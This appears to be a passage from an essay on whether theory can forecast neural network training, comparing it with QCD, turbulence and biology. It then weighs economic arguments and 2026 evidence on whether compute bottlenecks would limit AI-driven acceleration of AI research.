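But the size of a correction also depends on what multiplies the ratio. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, divide the network's output by an extra factor γ. To leading order, they find that training changes the neural tangent kernel by a relative amount proportional to

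γ²L/n.

If γ stays fixed, this expression goes to zero as the network gets wider, which is the lazy training limit. For a network to keep learning features at large width, γ has to grow as √n. Substituting γ = γ₀√n turns the expression into γ₀²L, which does not depend on width. With γ₀ = 1 and five hidden layers it equals 5, which is too large to use as a small parameter.

Bordelon and Pehlevan tested this on a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 units and 100 training examples. At γ₀ = 1, the expansion did not follow the real loss, but their full equations did, because they describe the whole population of hidden units and do not assume that the kernel changes little. The equations also matched a small nonlinear network trained on ten images almost perfectly from a width of about 500.

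Infinite width gives a theory of networks that learn features, but its equations still have to be solved on a computer. With P examples and T steps, solving them takes computing time proportional to P³T³, while training a network of width n on all the examples at every step takes time proportional to PTn². Solving the equations is therefore faster only if n is much larger than PT, which for 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps means a width of far more than a million units. Bordelon and Pehlevan suggest that a version for data seen only once could take less time.

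Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested how closely real networks follow this limit. They trained networks of many widths using the μP rule and looked for the width beyond which the results stopped changing. A width of 128 was enough for one pass through 5 million small images. Networks trained for four passes on ImageNet, a harder dataset, needed a width of about 512, and a transformer trained for one pass on a set of Wikipedia articles needed about 4,000.

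All these widths are realistic, and Vyas and colleagues conclude that infinitely wide networks are good models of real ones. Wide networks also agreed on individual predictions. However, the required width grew as training went on, and the Wikipedia set has only about 100 million tokens, while a run on 15 trillion tokens is about 150,000 times longer. The deviations were also more than random noise, since the average of many narrow networks did worse than one wide network.

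Simon and colleagues give a reason to expect this. An infinitely large network with a fixed amount of data can fit all of it perfectly, so this limit can't show how the loss depends on model size. Real models have far more data than width, and developers usually increase the data along with the model. In a useful limit, data and width would probably both have to go to infinity together, at a fixed ratio that is not small.

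How wide a network must be for infinite-width theory to apply also depends on its design. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) studies networks that apply the same weights repeatedly. In a network of this kind with width n, the infinite-width theory of how signals pass through the network starts to fail after about √n steps, compared with about n layers when each layer has separate weights. At a width of 10,000, that is about 100 steps instead of 10,000 layers.

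The learning rate is another possible small parameter, but developers set it too high to count as small. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) gives an example of a wide network that departs from both the solvable limit and its corrections when the learning rate is above a critical value. The edge of stability shows that ordinary training gets close to such a critical value.

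Width is thus a good small parameter for lazy training, and probably for the early part of many runs. The argument requires it to work at the end of a long run on text, which nobody has shown. Nobody has found a better parameter, though one may exist.

### The same hope in QCD

Physicists had a similar hope for quarks. QCD has no obvious small parameter at low energy, but Gerard 't Hooft proposed a less obvious one in 1974, as *On emergence in gauge theories at the 't Hooft limit* (2012) describes. Quarks come in three colours. 't Hooft replaced three with N, let N go to infinity while keeping g²N fixed, and expanded in 1/N. Keeping g²N fixed prevents the interactions from vanishing or blowing up, and keeping γ₀ fixed in a wide network has the same purpose.

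The limit greatly simplifies the theory. Physicists organise the calculation with diagrams, and only those that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines survive. But *The Evolution of Quantum Field Theory, From QED to Grand Unification* (2015) notes that nobody knows how to add up even these exactly. According to *50 Years of Quantum Chromodynamics* (2022), physicists have not managed to calculate particle properties directly from the expansion and still get the masses from the lattice.

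The expansion was still useful, because it explains many patterns among particles that would be hard to explain in other ways. *Large N QCD* argues that 1/3 is small enough to work with, partly because the first correction often vanishes and leaves an error of about 1/9. The μP rule is similarly useful in practice for training, although it came from a limit that nobody can solve for a large language model.

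Finding the infinite limit of even a fairly simple network can require a numerical experiment. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) studies networks with no nonlinear operation, but has no closed formula for their limiting output. The paper estimates that output by averaging over its largest networks. The error from finite width n fell as 1/√n, so halving it took four times the width, and the error from finite depth L fell roughly as 1/L. Lattice physicists similarly run simulations at several grid spacings and extrapolate to zero spacing.

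### Closer to turbulence than to quarks

Lattice QCD uses a formula, exp(−S), for the relative probability of each configuration, where S is the configuration's action. A program can generate configurations by any method that samples them with these probabilities. A similar formula for trained networks would let researchers sample them without simulating the training.

Neural network training need not settle into a thermal equilibrium. Physicists sometimes treat the loss L as an energy and the noise from random batches as a temperature T, which would suggest that the probability of a set of parameters is proportional to exp(−L/T). *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) explains that this can fail because the noise is stronger in some directions than in others and changes with the parameters and the data. The result of training can then depend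 on the path the parameters take. A turbulent flow is also out of equilibrium, because energy keeps entering at large scales and leaving at small ones.

Training and turbulence also both produce power laws in averages while the details remain hard to predict, and in both cases people disagree about what they want to know. The turbulence researcher Duraisamy writes in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* that even the goal of turbulence research is unclear. In training, people can agree on the loss but not on what would count as an honest model. However, tiny disturbances late in training usually have little effect, whereas in a turbulent flow they keep growing.

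### Where the analogy weakens

A training run is the system being studied, whereas a simulated proton is a model of a real one. But researchers can observe a physical system without computing its behavior. An engineer who can't simulate every eddy around a car can test the car in a wind tunnel, and a real protein folds in milliseconds. The only way to observe a full training run is to carry out all of its arithmetic.

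People also designed the update rule and can change it, whereas engineers can choose a smoother shape for a car but can't change the Navier-Stokes equations. AI researchers can pick a rule partly because its results are easier to predict, as they do with μP. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* gives residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, as another example. These raise the best ratio of depth to width, so some networks that were too deep become easier to train and simple enough for the expansion to describe. Developers will accept a more predictable rule only if it works about as well, as μP and residual connections do.

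A small neural network takes little compute to train, but it is a less faithful copy of a large one than an engineer's scale model is of the real object. Simon and colleagues compare the study of hyperparameters with the Reynolds number (Re), which engineers use to predict whether the flow in a pipe will be turbulent without solving for it. A quarter-scale car in a wind tunnel with air moving four times as fast has the same Re as the full-size car, so at speeds well below that of sound the flow around it has the same pattern. No known number lets a small network match a large one this closely. With μP, a small network can have the same best learning rate as a large one, but it still has a higher loss and lacks some of the large one's abilities.

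Researchers can read every variable in a training run, which few experimenters can do with a real fluid. This makes it much easier to test a proposed theory. Researchers still have to choose what to record, because storage is limited. For the run with 70 billion parameters and 940,000 steps, saving every parameter at every step would take about 260 petabytes at four bytes per parameter.

These differences mostly make training easier to study than a fluid. The data make it harder, because nobody has an equation for the text in a training set. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* finds no satisfying theory of data, and names as the closest attempt the single-index model, in which the correct answer is

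y = g(w·x).

Here the input x matters only through its position along one direction w, and g is some curve. Such data are simple enough for theorists to work out how hard it is to find w. Text depends on far more than one direction. Cagnetta and colleagues used two statistics to predict a scaling exponent, but that exponent describes only how quickly the loss falls.

AI researchers also keep replacing the training rule, whereas the Navier-Stokes equations have stayed the same for almost two centuries. A calculation that works for Adam may not work for its successor. Most researchers want a rule that trains a better model, not a solution to the current one, so their work is closer to Einstein's search for new field equations than to a chemist's work with the Schrödinger equation. But Einstein could check a candidate by hand against Mercury's orbit, while researchers usually have to test a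 new training rule by training a network.

### Physics, biology or engineering

Simon and colleagues compare deep linear networks to the hydrogen atom, infinite width to the limit of very many particles, and scaling laws to the laws of Kepler and Boyle, which people found by measurement long before anyone explained them. They also compare lazy and rich training to the way a material springs back from a small force but changes its internal structure under a large one.

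Some of the parallels are exact pieces of mathematics. In mechanics, a symmetry of the laws leads to a conserved quantity such as energy. In the two-layer network from the previous section, with strengths a and b, doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. The training equations then give

d(a² − b²)/dt = 2ab(s − ab) − 2ab(s − ab) = 0,

so a² − b² keeps its starting value. Simon and colleagues describe similar conserved quantities in nonlinear networks. They hold exactly only for infinitely small steps, and there are far too few of them to determine the path of billions of parameters.

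The proposed parallels with neural network training are mostly physics problems that were solved successfully. The equation for hydrogen has an exact solution, but the difficulty in chemistry began with helium, which has a second electron. Kepler's laws have a short derivation because the Sun is so much heavier than the planets. The parallels show what kinds of result a theory of training might contain, but they are weaker evidence that the hard cases will be solved. *Quick paper review*, a sceptical response, argues that toy models or experiments could have produced even μP, the theory's main practical success.

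Other researchers compare training to biological evolution, whose basic principles are simple but which produces intricate mechanisms (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). In a Quanta Magazine article (2025), the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra adapts a biologist's remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution, saying that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent. On this view, researchers should explain a mechanism in a trained model by finding out how it arose during training.

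Biology is the better guide to what a particular model has learned. Biologists learn the anatomy of a fish by dissecting it rather than deriving it from the laws of physics. Biology helps less with predicting a model before it exists, since biologists can't forecast which species will evolve either. AI researchers do have an advantage over biologists in that they can repeat a training run with a single change. *Interpretability through two lenses* accepts that people grow language models more than they engineer them, but still argues for seeking simple principles as well as dissecting models.

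At a 2017 conference, a speaker compared machine learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions usually come before the theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before they understood flight. LeCun also argued that the field abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because it preferred methods with guarantees.

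This is a good defence of building things without a theory, and it fits the comparison with turbulence well. Engineers built aeroplanes by combining partial theories, fitted formulas and wind tunnels. They still use all three in aerodynamics, which has to deal with turbulence, even though thermodynamics eventually gave them a strict limit on the efficiency of any heat engine.

### What insight has gained in the hard cases

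Researchers have developed more efficient algorithms, effective theories and learned shortcuts for the hard physical cases. Neural network training has a counterpart to each, but none is as strong as the best example from physics.

A more efficient algorithm gets the same answer with less computing. Better ways to split the quark force made lattice QCD practical at realistic quark masses, and reformulated equations and better coordinates stopped black-hole simulations from crashing. The closest match in neural network training is a program that computes the same gradients faster. Nobody has a general method that reaches the same final parameters in far fewer steps.

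A lattice QCD calculation has to give the right proton mass, however, whereas developers can accept a different network if it is at least as good. Optimisers such as Adam and Muon count as progress even though they change the path training takes. Algorithms that need less computation are therefore more promising in training than the comparison with QCD suggests, though they produce better models for the same computation and do not predict what a given run would have produced.

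Kolmogorov's theory of eddies and the effective-one-body model of black holes are good examples of effective theories. Scaling laws are the nearest counterpart for the loss, but researchers have to fit the constants, as engineers do with an averaged model. Central flows and Bordelon and Pehlevan's equations are based more firmly on the update rule, but take too much computing to replace a run. The infinite limits don't yet settle basic design choices either. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) observed that no existing theory showed how much a developer gains from extra width compared with extra depth for the same computation. An effective theory would be most useful if it were derived from the update rule and took little computing to apply, and no known result rules out such a theory.

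One shortcut is to train a network on many known results, as AlphaFold was trained on known protein structures. Duraisamy estimates that producing AlphaFold's data took about 100,000 years of work by PhD students. A similar network could predict the outcome of a training run from records of earlier runs, and early versions already predict scores on standard tests. Researchers could produce a large archive of small runs fairly cheaply, but large runs are few and companies rarely publish the details. A network trained on such an archive would have to predict results for models larger than any in the archive, and learned weather models did badly on storms stronger than those in their training data.

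## Whether better AI researchers would need fewer training runs

Researchers could skip some experiments if they could reliably forecast training runs, but they disagree about how many even very able researchers could skip. Some argue that nobody knows whether an idea works until someone trains a network with it, so the supply of computing power (compute) limits progress however good the researchers are. Others argue that better researchers would choose more promising ideas, test them on smaller networks, stop failing runs early, and sometimes work out the answer without an experiment.

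The answer matters most for a possible "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve the algorithms behind their successors faster and faster without new chips. If progress depends mainly on experiments, the acceleration would soon stop, because millions of AI researchers would be waiting for the same chips.

### The economists' version

Tom Davidson sets out the case for a limit in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using a formula that economists apply to factories:

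Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is the compute for experiments and L is research labour. All three are measured relative to today, so they start at 1. α is compute's share of the contribution, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution function because the elasticity, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), is the same for any mix of inputs.

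Suppose compute stays at 1 while labour grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights, ρ = −0.4 gives a cap of 0.5^(−2.5), or about 6 times today's pace, and ρ = −0.2 gives 0.5^(−5), or 32 times. The formula gives these speeds along the way:

| Research labour, with compute fixed | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
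| 1,000 times today's | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times today's | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | Unlimited |

At ten times today's labour the three columns hardly differ, so a modest increase in AI labour would not show which value is right.

Davidson quotes an argument for the cap from the research group Epoch AI. Economists have estimated σ at about 0.7 for US manufacturing, which corresponds to ρ = −0.4. Epoch argued that if AI research is similar, the acceleration would end before software became even ten times more efficient. Epoch acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research.

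Duraisamy uses a simpler rule from computer design, Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor S, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f + f/S), which cannot exceed 1/(1 − f). Duraisamy guesses that AI could help with 90% of the work in pure mathematics, for a maximum speedup of 10, but only 30% in commercial aviation, for a maximum of 1.4. Amdahl's law is the earlier formula with ρ = −1 and f = 1 − α.

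### Davidson's replies

Davidson doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. In the studies behind them, the ratio of labour to capital often changed only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. The studies also count additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whatever they have plenty of, which fast-thinking AI researchers might do in days.

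Davidson also finds the caps implausible. A ρ of −0.4 would mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make progress even ten times faster without more chips. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited thought, Davidson puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. But nobody has observed research under such conditions, and Davidson admits that a sceptic can accept the low cap.

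A more concrete reply is that researchers need experiments, and better algorithms reduce the compute each one takes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, an early language model, about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Lattice physicists made a similar gain when better algorithms let them run simulations with realistic quark masses.

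Sceptics answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, using perhaps 1% as much compute, and that they grow along with those runs. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over ten years, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. Even if this is true of the world, it may not be true of each company. A reader of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a forum copy of the essay, pointed out that a company could have kept running as many of these experiments by spending more.

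Some historical evidence suggests that large experiments matter. A University of Chicago team reviewed past algorithmic advances and ran small tests of its own. The team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate estimate that algorithms for training on text improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, so researchers who tested only small models would have missed part of the gain. But this evidence shows how much compute researchers used to find the advances, and better researchers might have needed less.

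### Bob, the abacus and the slow aliens

In a comment on the forum copy, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the formula treats today's labour and compute as if they happened to be in balance. Greenblatt imagined a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than normal. Bob could set his own labour to 1, assume ρ = −0.4, and conclude that billions of superintelligences would speed up progress less than sixfold. Yet today's companies are obviously far more than six times faster than Bob. The same reasoning would lead a company whose only computer is a man with an abacus to conclude that modern chips would help it very little.

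Greenblatt estimates that compute for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while labour grew perhaps 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If compute and labour were as hard to substitute for each other as ρ = −0.4 implies, labour should have become a severe bottleneck during that period.

Davidson replied that Bob would know his world was out of balance because he could not use the compute he had and nobody would pay for more. Today companies pay very high salaries and their researchers still ask for more compute, so neither input is a hard limit yet. Spending figures roughly support this. Parker Whitfill cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If spending reflects what each input contributes, the weight on compute is 0.59 instead of 0.5, which lowers the cap from about 6 to 4 for ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to 14 for ρ = −0.2.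 Equal weights are therefore a reasonable assumption, but small changes in the weights change the caps a lot.

Davidson accepted the historical point as good evidence against the simple formula. It is weaker evidence if K stands for the number of near-frontier experiments, because that number has changed much less than raw compute has. Here, Davidson thought Greenblatt's best argument was a thought experiment about a company with all of OpenAI's resources but a staff of aliens who think ten times more slowly, the best of them about as good as OpenAI's median employee. If the aliens would make much slower progress, it would be a strange coincidence if improving researchers beyond the level of OpenAI's present staff brought no further benefit. This is a good reason to doubt that progress is capped just above today's pace, though it does not show where the cap is.

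Time can also limit research. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, a project that needs 30 training runs of 11 days each takes at least 330 days, however fast the researchers think. They can shorten the project only by using smaller runs, training faster or finding a way to do some runs in parallel.

### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research directly. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 company-years. A company that keeps its costs as low as possible should choose its inputs so that

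ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant,

where K is research compute, H the number of staff, w their wage and r the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The fit gives σ = 2.58, which makes ρ positive and removes the cap.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could pay for, and estimated σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments. The estimates differ because compute got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive, as the largest training runs grew faster than compute prices fell. Wages made up a shrinking share of spending in both versions. This suggests that companies are substituting the other input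 for labour if that input is getting cheaper, but that they can't do without it if it is getting more expensive.

The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. As they point out, this makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. The simple version's result also depends on how they calculated compute prices. With a different method, σ fell to 0.89, about one standard error below 1. That corresponds to ρ = −0.12 and, with equal weights, a cap of more than 300 times today's pace. The 2026 paper that Whitfill and Wu wrote with Cunningham and other economists calls these findings inconclusive.

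Their model also includes x, the gain from extrapolating from small experiments, which bears more directly on whether calculation could replace training. If researchers can trust results from runs a thousandth of the size of the largest one, they can do 1,000 times as many, and x is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu hold x fixed, so it does not affect σ. But better researchers might raise it, and a theory of training is one way to do so. The μP rule already raises x for the learning rate, and scaling laws raise it for the loss. The Chicago team's findings suggest that x has been much smaller for major new algorithms.

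Researchers could measure some of this. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers or twice the compute. The theoretical paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour but leaves limits on experimental compute to later work.

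### Training a network by thought

Davidson's essay includes a thought experiment, which he credits to Greenblatt, in which labour replaces compute completely. With unlimited AI researchers, each could do part of a neural network's arithmetic in its head, and together they could run a whole experiment without a separate computer. Davidson grants that this is not feasible, but concludes that a formula with negative ρ must be wrong in the extreme limit.

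If the AI researchers worked out a training run by thinking, they would still be simulating it directly, only on different hardware. They would have to do every multiplication in the run, and thinking is a very inefficient way to multiply. A language model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce one token, so if it needs ten tokens to work out one multiplication, it uses 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP to do the work of one. A graphics processor can run a tiny experiment of 10¹⁵ FLOP in a few seconds. Doing the same experiment by thought would take more than 200 times as much computation as training the 70-billion-parameter model.

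If eight billion people each did one multiplication by hand every ten seconds, they would need about 250 million years to complete the full training run.

The example therefore shows that AI labour can replace compute only by using compute itself. Better researchers would save compute only if a shortcut exists, such as a formula for the final loss, and they find it. A computer could then evaluate the formula directly, without anyone having to imitate the network in their head.

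### Relativity from a few minutes of video

Some people make the much stronger claim that a sufficiently intelligent mind could infer general relativity from a few minutes of ordinary video. They reason that a program for the theory might need only a few thousand bits, ignoring running time, while the video contains many millions. Few other theories that short would fit the video, so a mind that preferred simple explanations should find the right one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, went further in the story *That Alien Message*, in which a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

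titotal, a computational physicist, replies that the video doesn't contain the necessary information. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. In ten seconds this would move each apple about a nanometre, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. A viewer who knew nothing about the Earth would see both apples fall in the same direction rather than towards each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's law. An accelerating spaceship would produce the same video. The corrections from relativity are smaller still, because GM/(rc²) at the Earth's surface is less than a billionth. More frames would mostly repeat the same information.

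A short theory can be easy to write down but impossible to identify from the wrong data. Physicists chose relativity over Newton's theory with the help of telescopes and centuries of records of Mercury's orbit.

The same physicist later made an argument from computational chemistry that is closer to the problem of training. An AI system with internet access can look up the laws of physics, so the hard part is working out what they imply. The example is the band gap, a range of energies that a material's electrons cannot have, which determines the colour of an LED. The simplest density functional often gets the gap wrong by a factor of two or more. GW, a more accurate method, was still off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

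Suppose a supercomputer takes one minute to treat 100 electrons with the simple functional and 100 minutes with GW. Computing time grows as N³ for the simple functional and N⁴ for GW, so 10,000 electrons would take about two years with the simple functional and about 19,000 years with GW. Neither method guarantees an error below 1% for an arbitrary crystal. Even an exact solution would not be enough to predict the band gap of a real piece of silicon, because the gap also depends on impurities that someone has to measure.

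These figures are for existing methods, and a more able chemist might find a better approximation. But intelligence does not guarantee that a better approximation exists, or that there is a shortcut for neural network training.

### AI systems doing AI research in 2026

AI systems now do enough AI research to provide some evidence on this question. In 2025, a Google DeepMind system called AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu. By 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally did better on a set of optimisation problems than people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but the models still failed most complex debugging problems.

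Companies also report large gains in productivity. Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a broader survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

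Cunningham and colleagues compared Anthropic's estimate with what a self-sustaining acceleration would need. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Improving algorithms by a given percentage has required research effort to grow by about the same percentage, and a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. For progress to accelerate without more people or chips, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. A fourfold gain over the 16 points between early 2025 and mid-2026 is only 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. The recent gain per point may be higher than this average, and they think the effect of each point is rising. In October 2026, Epoch AI answered "Not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate AI research.

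These figures measure output per person, but the dispute is about output per experiment. The most relevant evidence is Anthropic's comparison of research decisions. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Better decisions should mean fewer wasted runs, but the number of runs saved can't be worked out from this percentage.

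The number of runs also depends on what the AI systems improve. Programmers can test faster code with a short benchmark, but testing a new network design requires training. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking takes few resources, though some of those gains are limited. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

AI researchers also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Outsiders can't tell how many training runs this work replaced or added, because companies don't publish detailed breakdowns of their experimental compute. A company whose researchers needed half as many runs for each discovery might well do the same number of runs and look for twice as many discoveries.
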